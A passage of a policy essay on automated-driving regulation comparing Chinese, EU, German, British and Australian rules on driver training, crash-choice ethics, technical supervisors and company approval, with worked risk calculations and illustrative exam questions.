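For lane changes, the draft specifies how much the car may inconvenience a driver coming up from behind in the next lane. It allows the car to cross the line only if the other driver could match its speed by braking no harder than 3 metres per second every second, after a short delay, and still be at least one second behind. The distance this requires is

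gap = speed difference × delay + speed difference² ÷ (2 × 3) + distance the car travels in one second

Suppose the car is doing 90 km/h and the driver behind is doing 120, a difference of 8.3 metres per second. The delay is 0.4 seconds if the system has already been tracking the other vehicle for at least a second. The gap must be 3.3 + 11.6 + 25 metres, or about 40 metres. If the car pulled out with a gap of 30 metres, the same braking would leave the other driver 15 metres, or 0.6 seconds, behind.

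This rule is an ethics setting, but drivers don't need training or a test on it, because the ministry proposed the numbers and no customer could change them.

The draft requires a "suitable" sideways distance when the car crosses a lane line to pass a slow cyclist, but it gives no figure, so manufacturers would have to choose one. The car must also keep showing the driver its following distance, as a time or as one of several levels. If the manufacturer lets drivers change that distance, they can transfer risk to the people in front by shortening it, and they ought to understand this first.

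### What European learners will have to know

In 2016 the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, urged the European Union to make sure that drivers knew how to take over from automation in an emergency, as Taylor (2016) reported in *License tests for autonomous cars*. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2205* (2025) will require theory tests to include questions on the advantages, limits and risks of driver assistance and automated driving. Learners must know where they can use each system, when it might prompt them to take over, what they remain responsible for while it is on, and how it can affect their attention. During the road test, the examiner must assess whether they use such systems properly.

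The directive came into force on 25 November 2025, according to ECOO's *Vision and eyesight provisions in the updated EU Driving Licences Directive 2025* (2025). Learners will not notice a difference immediately, because national governments have three years to change their laws and another year to start applying them. Only people applying for a licence will face the new questions, so a driver who passed in 1995 could buy a car with the latest software without having to answer them.

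The European and Chinese approaches have opposite weaknesses. A European learner will take a supervised exam, but probably only once. The exam will cover systems in general, even though manufacturers design their controls differently and drivers may have to switch on the same function in different ways in different cars. A Chinese driver will learn about the system in his car and will have to refresh his knowledge, but he may do so alone, with nobody checking that he paid attention.

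### Does the training work?

*Assessing Training Methods for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Autonomous Vehicle Functions* (Murtaza, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared a video with a written manual at RMIT University in Melbourne. The 48 participants, mostly students and staff, all had driving licences. Everyone watched a video that demonstrated two functions, then had 15 minutes to read a four-page manual, concentrating on two other functions. They then drove a simulator with a gaming steering wheel and received recorded instructions to switch the functions on or off.

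| Function | Where the button was | How participants learned it | Used it correctly | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Steering wheel | Video | 100% | 3.2 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | Steering wheel | Manual | 79% | 4.2 seconds |
| Lane keeping | Gear-shift panel | Video | 77% | 4.0 seconds |
| Adaptive cruise control | Gear-shift panel | Manual | 68% | 5.3 seconds |

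Murtaza and colleagues conclude that video training works better. The differences in response time were statistically significant, but the comparison has a serious flaw. All participants learned a given function the same way, so nobody can tell whether they found the Autopilot button faster because of the video or because the button was easier to remember. The manual also described all four functions, so participants had two chances to learn the ones in the video. A better design would have had half the participants learn Autopilot from the video and the other half from the manual.

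The experiment also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much either method helped. Speed and accuracy mostly measured whether people could find a button, though Murtaza and colleagues treat them as signs that people understood the systems. Participants could have pressed every button correctly while believing that adaptive cruise control would stop for a parked lorry.

Minutes after reading about adaptive cruise control, almost a third of these university students and staff failed to operate it correctly. This worst result may be the most useful one for regulators, because it suggests that a driver who ticks a box to confirm that he has read and understood the instructions may know very little.

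The experiment can't show how long the effects of the training last, because participants started driving soon after it. People who use a function every day will probably remember which button to press. They are more likely to forget what the system can't do, since they might drive for years without meeting a broken-down lorry in their lane, and every uneventful trip gives them more reason to trust the car. China's periodic confirmations could help, but only if drivers have to recall the system's limits instead of agreeing that they once read them.

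Researchers in the United States are still working out what good training would look like. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) began with an expert panel and a review of existing research. A convincing trial would randomly assign new owners to no lesson, a video, or a video with a test, and examine them again six months later. It would also use their cars' records to check whether they watched the road more carefully. Courses for licensed drivers have done little to reduce crashes, so people who learn more about automation may not use it more safely.

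### What the tests leave out

These lessons teach the driver that the system can fail, that he must keep watching, and that he may be to blame if he doesn't. None of them explains how his choice of setting affects other people. When XPeng introduced its test, it also published measures of NGP's performance, such as how often the driver had to take over per 100 kilometres and how many lane changes succeeded. A lane change could count as a success even if someone in the next lane had to brake hard.

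The gap would matter even more in a driverless car. The passenger doesn't supervise the driving, so most of what XPeng and the European Union want drivers to learn would no longer apply. But a passenger who could still choose how closely the car followed others would need to know what the existing lessons leave out.

European governments could add this without changing the directive. The directive already requires questions on safe following distances, the dangers to pedestrians and other vulnerable people, and the risks of automation. It also lets each country write its own questions. An examiner could combine these subjects by asking who is in more danger when a driver changes a setting. The four questions below are illustrations, and no authority uses them.

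| Question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|
| You change your car's following distance from two seconds to one. Who is in more danger? | The people in the car ahead as well as those in your own, and perhaps the driver behind, if your car has to brake harder |
| You choose a profile that pulls out into smaller gaps. Who has to react, and what if they are slow? | The driver coming up behind in the next lane, who must brake and may hit you or be hit from behind |
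| You set the car to wait for a longer gap before it turns across traffic. Who is safer, and who is worse off? | Your passengers and people in oncoming vehicles are safer, while drivers queuing behind you lose time and may become impatient |
| You are late and choose the fastest profile. How would you justify this to someone walking along the road? | A reason that takes account of the extra danger to her, not just that you are in a hurry or will pay any fine |

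An examiner can calculate the answer to the question about following distance. At 100 km/h, two seconds is 56 metres and one second is 28. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and yours starts braking half a second later at 6 m/s². From two seconds behind, your car stops with about 26 metres to spare. From one second behind, it hits the other car at 18 km/h, and the people in that car might get whiplash because of your setting, which they never saw.

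The question about waiting for a longer gap would identify people who assume that the most cautious setting is best for everyone. That setting may well be the right choice, but someone who can't think of anybody it inconveniences hasn't weighed its drawbacks. The question about being late tests moral understanding. Its answers would need trained markers, as an ethics consultant's portfolio does, so it would suit people choosing settings for a fleet better than millions of motorists.

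A selfish driver could answer all four questions correctly and still choose the one-second gap, but he could no longer claim that he hadn't known whom he was endangering. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 on crashes involving driver assistance, according to an unofficial guide, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guidance covers cases that combine a driver's fault with a vehicle defect, as well as manufacturers' misleading claims. A court might use a record of the driver's answers to help establish what he understood, and a record of the lesson to establish what the manufacturer had told him.

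### People who click through

The obvious objection is that drivers will treat the lesson like a website's terms and conditions. XPeng stopped people from skipping its video, but a driver can leave a video playing without watching it. If the test is on his phone, someone else can also take it for him.

How well a pass shows that a driver knows the material depends heavily on the rules for retakes. Suppose a quiz has nine questions with four options each, and shows the driver which answers were wrong. If the questions stay the same and retakes are unlimited, he can pass within four attempts without learning anything about the car, just by trying a new option wherever he was wrong. If the quiz draws new questions each time and requires eight correct answers, his chance of passing by guessing falls to about 1 in 9,400 per attempt. A manufacturer could make this change cheaply, but it has little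 reason to annoy people who have just bought its cars, so the regulator would have to set the pass mark and check a sample of the questions.

A supervised exam would deal with cheating. Governments already run theory tests where staff check candidates' identity, and could add a short exam on automation for licensed drivers. Drivers would have to spend time and money on it, and many would resent it. Auto Express doubts that Europeans will tolerate intrusive safety features as readily as Chinese drivers do. A supervised exam therefore seems reasonable only for settings that can seriously endanger other people.

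A simulator could show candidates the danger. The European directive already allows examiners to use one to test how learners respond to hazards, which they can't safely stage on a real street. A candidate could choose a following distance, have the car ahead brake suddenly, and then watch the same few seconds from the back seat of that car. This might persuade some drivers more than being told a distance in metres. Murtaza and colleagues used a gaming wheel, so the equipment may not need to be elaborate, but examiners would have to mark the candidate's prediction and choice of distance, not how quickly he braked.

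Any certificate would also go out of date if updates changed the settings, as they have changed Tesla's speed profiles. City News Service quotes Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association as saying that China will require safety checks, including road tests, before manufacturers release updates that affect how the car drives. Those checks should catch dangerous software, but the driver won't learn from them that his usual profile now leaves less room for motorcyclists.

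It would be better to retest drivers only when an update changes how a setting affects people outside the car, and to ask just one or two new questions. Retesting everyone after every update would teach people to click through the questions faster. For example, before a driver could select an updated profile again, the car might show him the old and new following distances and ask who is now at greater risk.

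European licensing law offers a model for drivers who haven't passed the extra test. Someone who takes the driving test in an automatic car gets a code on her licence that restricts her to automatics. She can have it removed by passing another test or completing at least seven hours of training in a manual car. Similarly, a driver without the extra qualification could use automation at its default settings, but would need the qualification to choose settings that put other people at more risk. Governments would have to issue it separately from a driving licence so that blind passengers in driverless cars could earn it too.

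## Germany: limits on crash choices and qualified supervisors

German law bans certain crash settings in every driverless car, so nobody can choose them, and requires the car's owner to provide a qualified supervisor. It does not require passengers to take a lesson or pass a test.

### The Ethics Commission

The bans go back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed to draw up ethical guidelines. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led its 14 members. They included law professors, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a national motoring club and the federation of consumer organisations. None of them came from an organisation for cyclists, pedestrians or disabled people. The members held five full meetings, heard outside experts and went on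 test drives in experimental cars.

The Commission agreed on 20 rules. Manufacturers should mainly prevent dilemmas by building cars that drive defensively and put vulnerable people at as little risk as possible. If a crash is unavoidable, the car should damage property or hurt an animal when this prevents injury to a person. The Commission knew this rule could have bad results, for example if the car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill, but adopted it because engineers could apply it and it would usually reduce harm.

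The rules strictly prohibit any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, which means sacrificing one person to save several. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. No manufacturer can program a choice between lives in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because such a choice depends too much on the situation.

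Only the last of the 20 rules mentions teaching or testing users. It calls for driving lessons to teach the correct use of these systems and for learners to take a test on it. The European Union's new theory questions have a similar focus. A learner could meet this requirement without ever considering how a car should distribute risk. Someone who never takes driving lessons, such as a blind passenger, would learn about these systems only through the "general digital education" that the same rule recommends.

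The members were wary of the state dictating moral choices. They described a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could decide for himself whether to go over the cliff to avoid them, but in an automated car somebody else would have made that choice for him, even if it was the right one. They also thought that drivers who can override a system should be free to make unreasonable choices, such as a more aggressive driving style. That is a good argument for letting people risk their own lives, but aggressive driving also endangers others.

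### Where the members disagreed

In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane. It held that the state must not use innocent passengers merely as a means of saving people on the ground. The Commission followed this reasoning when it banned offsetting.

But the commission also thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims might be justifiable if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Nobody would know in advance who would die, so the rule would be in everyone's interest when the manufacturer wrote it. The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which can harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand.

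It is hard to reduce everyone's risk equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 cars a year must hit either a lone pedestrian or a couple, and always kill whoever they hit. If they hit each equally often, 15 lone pedestrians and 30 people in couples die. If they always spare the couple, 30 lone pedestrians die. Total deaths fall from 45 to 30, but people who usually walk alone face twice the risk. They are in the same position as the solo commuter under Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting.

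The members agreed on which personal features a car must ignore. Even with their legal and philosophical training, they could not agree on whether it may consider numbers when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save. Choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study.

### What section 1e rules out

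Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2021 to let driverless cars operate regularly in approved areas. A committee of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, explained in its report that this required rules for the people involved as well as the cars.

Section 1e of the amended Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

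The transport ministry's ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), sets more detailed rules for approving and operating these cars. As amended in May 2026, it forbids ranking the protection of people outside the car below that of its occupants. Some call this the "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes representative had reportedly said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

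| Preference | Position under German law |
|---|---|
| Property or animals over human life | Forbidden |
| Young over old, women over men, or rich over poor | Forbidden |
| Passengers over people outside the car | Forbidden |
| People outside the car over passengers | No explicit ban |
| More lives over fewer | No explicit rule |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers | Unclear, since crossing illegally is conduct rather than an obvious personal characteristic |

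Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young and people of high social status. German law now prevents passengers, manufacturers or a majority of voters from choosing either preference, unless parliament changes the law. The visitors' preference for saving more lives was slightly stronger than their preference for sparing the young, but parliament neither required cars to save the greater number nor adopted the Commission's ban on offsetting. A 2022 European Union regulation on approving driverless cars similarly bans weighing people by personal characteristics and putting passengers first, and has no explicit rule on the number of people to save.

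The ban on using personal characteristics may have little effect on manufacturers for now. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, or always tell how many people are in front of the car. Hölzer, a doctoral researcher, works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity.

He also describes unequal treatment that a ban on weighing people may not prevent. Children are harder to detect because they are small, and a system may miss people who rarely appear in its training data. A car could therefore endanger children more than adults without using age in any decision. Somebody has to label the test data by group and compare the results to find out whether it does. Hölzer thinks policymakers must decide how much of this inequality to accept, since engineers can reduce it but not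 eliminate it.

### One pedestrian or two

Suppose two people step in front of a driverless car that cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, each has a 30 per cent chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 0.6. If it swerves, it has a 50 per cent chance of killing a woman on the pavement.

The ordinance requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody. Neither would work here. Section 1e gives all three lives the highest priority and rules out decisions based on who they are, but it has no rule for choosing between one person and two. A manufacturer could argue for swerving because it reduces expected deaths from 0.6 to 0.5, or against it because it would sacrifice an uninvolved woman, which the Commission opposed.

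Hölzer thinks the car should brake. He reads the duty to reduce harm as allowing a swerve only if its results are sufficiently foreseeable, and they rarely are. Other people may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road can roll over or hit something its sensors missed. In this example, if the software has underestimated the woman's risk by just 15 percentage points, swerving causes 0.65 expected deaths and is worse than braking.

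Hölzer finds support in a United Nations regulation on level 3 cars. It permits a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not hit another road user, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. Although a level 3 car has a person on board who can take over, Hölzer argues that this makes no difference a moment before a crash, when there is no time to hand over control.

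His argument is persuasive for today's cars, and it is consistent with Davnall's point that swerving uses grip the tyres need for braking. But it depends on uncertainty, and Hölzer limits it to the period before engineers can manage that uncertainty. If a future car could estimate the risks accurately, section 1e would still not determine whether it should hit one person or two.

Supporters of saving the greater number often appeal to public opinion, including a figure of 81.6 per cent from Bigman and Gray's second study. Hölzer believes that Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who cite this figure in a 2025 book, have reversed its meaning. He says the study's supplementary data show that 81.6 per cent wanted the car to treat both groups equally and only 17.9 per cent wanted it to save more lives. If he is right, the study is evidence that most people would rather cars did not count lives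 when they can avoid it.

### Passenger or pedestrian

In Millar's imaginary case, a car carrying a passenger named Steve must either hit a child at the mouth of a tunnel or crash into the wall. German law bars both Steve and the manufacturer from setting the car to put his safety first.

The ethical knob proposed by Contissa and colleagues gives a passenger's life and a stranger's equal weight at 0.5. The German limit would rule out every higher setting, so a mother could not turn the knob up to favour her own child in the back seat.

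The ordinance has no explicit rule against the lower half of the dial, where the child's life counts at least as much as Steve's. Suppose that swerving has a 90 per cent chance of killing Steve, and going straight has a 70 per cent chance of killing the child. At 0.5, the car goes straight, because the child's risk is lower. At 0.3, it swerves, because the weighted risk is 0.27 for Steve (0.3 × 0.9) and 0.49 for the child (0.7 × 0.7). A court might still reject the 0.3 setting, because the Commission refused to impose a duty on car users to sacrifice themselves.

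The question of numbers comes up again if Steve has three friends in the car. A manufacturer that gave all five people equal weight might protect the four passengers rather than the child. It could say that it had only counted lives and had not favored passengers.

### The technical supervisor

The Road Traffic Act requires every driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who does not drive the car but can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres. Her work usually begins when the car sends her a signal.

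Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid white line. The car may not cross the line on its own, so it turns on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can find. The Act calls this a minimal-risk condition. The car suggests a way past the van and sends the supervisor data about the scene. She may approve the manoeuvre if she can judge the situation from the data and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If she specifies a manoeuvre herself, the car checks it and must refuse if it would endanger anyone.

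She must also switch off the automation when the car signals her to, respond to reports about its technical condition, and contact the passengers after it has stopped in a minimal-risk condition. Under the ordinance, she must find out why it stopped and whether the stop was necessary before she lets it continue. If a defect caused the stop, she must take over the driving manually until it is fixed. If the stopped car is itself a danger, removing it from the road immediately takes priority, and she investigates afterwards using the recorded data.

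She can use assistants, whose qualifications differ from hers:

| Requirement | Supervisor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education or experience | A degree or state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering | Three years' work in transport or with motor vehicles |
| Training from the manufacturer | Yes, with no fixed interval for repeating it | At least once a year, ending in a practical test with simulated breakdowns |
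| Driving licence for that class of vehicle | Yes | Only to drive the car or approve manoeuvres |
| Reliability | Certificate of conduct and driving records, with no more than three penalty points | No separate points limit |
| Training in ethics | None | None |

The limit on points is strict, because German drivers lose their licence only at eight points. It tests how someone behaves on the road rather than how skilfully they drive. Requiring a licence also makes sense, since the supervisor may have to drive the car. A blind engineer could not do that, although she could understand a crash setting as well as anybody.

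The annual test for assistants seems better designed than most lessons carmakers give their customers, because candidates have to deal with something going wrong instead of confirming that they have read a manual. Oddly, the ordinance sets no testing interval for the supervisor, whose knowledge will also go out of date when the software changes.

### Can the supervisor change a preference?

The ordinance does not let the supervisor choose how the car weighs risks (an "ethical knob"), and she has no time to intervene in a crash. Anyone who alters an approved car needs permission from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's federal motor transport authority, before using it. The KBA must withdraw approval if an unauthorised change means that the car no longer meets the conditions for it.

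She does make smaller moral choices. When she sends a car across a solid line, she saves its passengers time but exposes anyone coming the other way to some risk. The Act forbids her to endanger traffic, but no manoeuvre is perfectly safe, so she has to judge how much risk is too much. Suppose she approves 20 such manoeuvres on each of 250 working days a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a collision. She should expect one collision in 20 years and would probably think her standard was cautious, but a company with 100 supervisors like her should expect five collisions a year.

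Engineering training would help her with that calculation if she had the fleet's records, but it would not help her decide whether fewer delays justify five collisions. The annual practical test could easily cover this kind of judgment. The examiner might ask an assistant to explain who a manoeuvre could hurt and why the passengers' delay justified the risk.

### What the manufacturer may still decide

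Germany also regulates everyday driving. Driverless cars must obey speed limits and keep the legal distance from the vehicle ahead. When another road user has priority, the ordinance requires the car to stay more than three seconds from a possible impact, unless the manufacturer can justify a shorter time with a safety assessment. German traffic law requires drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in towns and 2 metres elsewhere.

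If the invented example of passing a cyclist took place in a German town, this would forbid the selfish choice of leaving only 1.0 metre. The manufacturer could still choose between 1.5 metres, which minimises total harm, and 2.0 metres, which spreads it more evenly. Over 26 million passes a year, the smaller gap would produce 52 collisions with cyclists and 26 with oncoming cars, while the larger gap would produce 26 with cyclists and 78 with oncoming cars. The manufacturer would have much the same freedom to set the weights for total risk, equality and worst case in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

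As Hölzer recounts, Paulo and Kirchmair object to this freedom. They argue that rules for machines must be more precise than rules for people, and that "Regulation needs to talk to code". They want regulation to specify how to treat probabilities and to restrain companies' self-interest, while leaving engineers room to find good technical solutions. A human driver told to avoid harm can use his judgment, but a programmer has to turn that instruction into numbers. If parliament does not set those numbers, the manufacturer must, and it has little reason to disclose its choices.

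One argument for leaving the numbers out of the law is that nobody could choose them well beforehand. The Commission thought real dilemmas too varied for general rules, and a formula fixed in 2021 might have required cars to make estimates that they still cannot make reliably. Parliament also has a constitutional reason for caution, since a law requiring cars to kill one person to save two could face the same objection as the law on hijacked planes. But if the law leaves the choice open, an engineer makes it in private and parliament does not have to defend it.

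Manufacturers' freedom is limited because every car needs approval from the KBA. The ordinance lets the KBA demand access to software and algorithms, and it requires tests that can show the car is safer than one with a human driver. But a car could pass that comparison while shifting risk from its passengers to cyclists, as long as total risk fell. Local authorities must also refuse to approve an operating area if the cars would endanger people "significantly" more than ordinary local traffic does. This limit resembles Geisslinger and colleagues' maximum acceptable risk, but it has no numerical value.

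The ordinance also lists no personal qualifications for the manufacturer's staff who set the risk weights in an approved car. The people responsible for maintaining the car must be master mechanics or have a technical qualification and three years' experience. Anyone developing a car under a test permit must have enough technical knowledge. The requirements for the manufacturer of an approved car are documents, safety analyses and tests, whereas Britain plans to assess the company itself.

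The German model is hard to judge because there is little practical experience with it. Bitkom, which represents the digital industry and wants rules that are cheaper and easier to follow, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from trials to regular service has stalled in Germany while other countries have advanced faster. Requiring every supervisor to have an engineering qualification may add to the cost. But the larger gap is that nobody examines the moral understanding of the people who choose the remaining settings, and dropping the engineering requirement would not address that.

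As a partial remedy, the Commission had suggested transparent guidance on programming, communicated to the public and reviewed by a suitable independent body. Under the approval procedure, the KBA receives the manufacturer's documents and may request more information if it needs it to decide. It could ask how much risk to a bystander the car accepts when it swerves, who chose that figure, and what they would tell the bystander.

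## Britain and Australia: approving the company instead of the user

German law sets qualifications for the people who supervise a driverless car, but none for the people who choose its risk weights. Britain plans to approve the company that employs the people who choose the weights. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company must be responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives, and the government can investigate that company, fine it or take its vehicles off the road.

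### Two roles for companies

The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for how the car drives. If a car can travel with nobody on board who could take control, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. The operator tracks, maintains and insures the cars, and deals with problems during journeys. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare this role to a bus operator's.

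| | Authorised self-driving entity | Licensed operator |
|---|---|---|
| General responsibility | The car continues to drive safely and legally | Someone detects and responds to problems during journeys |
| Repute | Good | Good |
| Finances | Good financial standing | Good financial standing |
| Capability | Can competently meet the requirements for keeping the car safe and legal | Can competently meet the requirements for overseeing journeys |
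| What it can lose | The authorisation for its cars | Its licence |

The Act leaves ministers to write regulations that define good repute and set how much money a company needs. Bus and lorry firms in Britain already face similar tests of repute and finances, but most also need a transport manager, a named person who has passed an exam in running vehicles safely and legally. The Act doesn't require an equivalent for self-driving cars.

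The minister can withdraw an authorisation if the company has broken a requirement, if the car has committed a traffic offence, or if it no longer drives safely and legally everywhere it is supposed to. The minister can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while investigating. A single authorisation may cover every car of one type, so a suspension could stop a whole fleet. The minister can also order the company to change how its cars behave, make it compensate people it has harmed or inconvenienced, and impose fines that may depend on its turnover.

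### The careful and competent driver

British criminal law judges motorists by what a competent and careful driver would do. Falling below that standard is careless driving, and falling far below it is dangerous driving. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, describes how the standard came to apply to driverless cars. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, consulted on whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through his own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions recommended that the government choose.

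The government chose the first option, and Parliament wrote it into the Act as a minimum. The minister must write safety principles so that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. He could have set a higher standard, but the Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined one, that it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation, and that it would delay cars that could save lives.

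The standard is stricter than it sounds, because average drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, though some critics find it too low for a machine that never gets tired. The department cites Waymo's research, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo also claims 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. These are one company's figures from American cities, and they don't show how its cars would compare with a careful driver in London.

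The department adds that many average drivers have the skill to be competent but are not always careful. This is Evans's distinction between performance and behaviour. In a self-driving car, behaviour depends largely on the settings.

Officials plan to assess automated cars much as they assess learner drivers. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for these cars. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Neither standard applies to the engineers who choose the car's following distance.

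This is reasonable, because driving skill is poor evidence that someone would choose settings well. But the standard can only rule out bad settings. One careful driver might leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of space and another 2.0, and an examiner would pass both.

### Ten draft principles

In June 2026 the department published ten draft principles for deciding whether a car drives safely. Most describe good driving, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, slowing down in bad weather and behaving predictably. Two are about how the car treats different people. Under Principle 6, cars should improve road safety for everyone, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should also interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.

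The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, reports that 85 per cent of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a fairness principle. Opponents said that the planned United Nations rules already covered fairness, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. Eleven responses came from safety and road-user groups and seven from vehicle manufacturers or technology developers, but none came from disability groups. Several respondents feared that sensors would fail to recognise wheelchair users, or people with darker skin, as some facial recognition systems have.

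Principle 6 would prevent a company from making its passengers safer by greatly increasing the danger to cyclists, but it wouldn't determine how the company divides a safety improvement among road users. In this invented example, three fleets cover the same distance as a group of careful human drivers.

| | People injured in the cars | Cyclists and pedestrians injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human drivers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
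| Fleet A | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Fleet B | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fleet C | 10 | 110 | 120 |

Fleet C would probably fail, because it leaves people outside the cars worse off than before. Fleets A and B both make everyone safer and injure the same number of people in total. Principle 7 might favour B, but it doesn't specify how much extra protection people outside the car should get. A company that sells rides to passengers has a commercial reason to prefer A.

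For crashes, the draft says only that the car should "seek to minimise the potential for harm" when risks occur. This is close to the rule Gogoll and Müller proposed, and it leaves open the same questions, such as how to weigh injuries against deaths. Unlike German law, the draft does not explicitly ban putting passengers first or weighing people by personal characteristics.

Principle 7 names children, older adults and disabled people as groups to be considerate around. That makes sense as a driving-style setting, since a child is more likely to run into the road and an older person may need longer to cross. It would be much more controversial as a crash setting, where it could mean killing an adult to save a child. The department doesn't distinguish between the two settings.

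The department also rejected numerical targets, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet them. About five people die on British roads for every billion miles driven. At that rate, a trial fleet driving 10 million miles a year would average one death every 20 years, so several years without a death would prove very little. Collisions and injuries are more common, so they would give results sooner. Some respondents wanted the government to publish collision and injury figures separately for each type of road user, which would help distinguish Fleet A from Fleet B.

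The draft contains no principle on explainability, a company's ability to explain why its car behaved as it did. The department thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can handle this better. Some respondents objected that leaving it out could weaken ethical oversight, and they have a point. A cyclist who wants to know why cars pass her so closely needs the reason for the setting as well as evidence that the fleet is safe on average.

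The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne explain that the law firm Stewarts would require cars to minimise risk actively instead of merely seeking to, and that it thought "be considerate around" was too weak for vulnerable road users. The technology industry group techUK was more supportive. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, it backs the careful and competent standard and the lack of numerical targets, but asks for more guidance and for officials to apply the principles flexibly.

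In October 2026, the principles were still a draft. The department had yet to analyse the responses, and techUK expected the remaining consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement of principles, and the minister cannot authorise any car under the Act until they do. He must also consult organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety. These requirements give the principles more democratic legitimacy than a manufacturer's private choice or an online poll. Later revisions will get less scrutiny, because they take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

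The Department for Transport expects the full scheme to be in place in the second half of 2027. Passenger services can start earlier under a separate permit scheme. The department's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced that the government had laid regulations for it before Parliament in April 2026. The department is also setting up a panel to advise on accessibility, so disabled people may at least influence how the services treat them.

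### What the people in the car must be able to do

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, such as on motorways. The "user-in-charge" is anyone in a position to take over while the car is driving itself. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* equates this arrangement with level 3, so the car is not driverless in the sense used here.

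A user-in-charge must be qualified and fit to drive. She must stay awake in the driving seat and may not use a mobile phone, because the car may alert her to take control. The car must give her enough time to respond and handle the situation safely if she doesn't. She remains responsible for insurance, tolls and children's seat belts, but not for how the car drives itself. A driving licence suits this role because she may have to drive.

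Passengers in a car that needs no user-in-charge don't need any qualification. Someone who is blind or has failed a driving test can ride alone, because passengers don't have to supervise the car and the operator must respond if something goes wrong. Germany would require a technical supervisor with an engineering qualification for the same journey, while Britain leaves the operator to find suitable staff, subject to any requirements in the regulations.

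The draft principles don't mention driving styles that a passenger or user-in-charge might select. A company offering them would presumably have to show that the car was safe and legal in every one. A profile that broke the speed limit, as Tesla's faster ones can, would conflict with the first principle and give the minister grounds to withdraw the authorisation. The company might still let users choose whether the car leaves 1.5 or 2.0 metres when passing a cyclist.

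Contissa and colleagues wanted the ethical knob to make the user answerable for her choice, but if a user-in-charge in Britain chose 1.5 metres, the Act would generally protect her from prosecution for how the car then drove. The company would therefore have good reason to offer only settings it was prepared to defend.

### Australia leaves ethics out

Australia also focuses on the company, but in 2018 its National Transport Commission, which advises the country's governments, decided not to ask companies about ethics. Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues criticised that decision in their 2024 paper, *Government's Response to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*.

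Under the Commission's plan, a company certifies that it has processes for managing safety risks under 11 headings, including system design, traffic law, cybersecurity and how the car behaves on the road. The company does its own testing, and the government checks that the processes exist. The Commission considered a separate heading for ethics but decided that it would duplicate the safety criteria, which already covered most of the subject, and might conflict with them. It conceded that the criteria might not help a car choose between human lives, but thought nobody could program such a choice.

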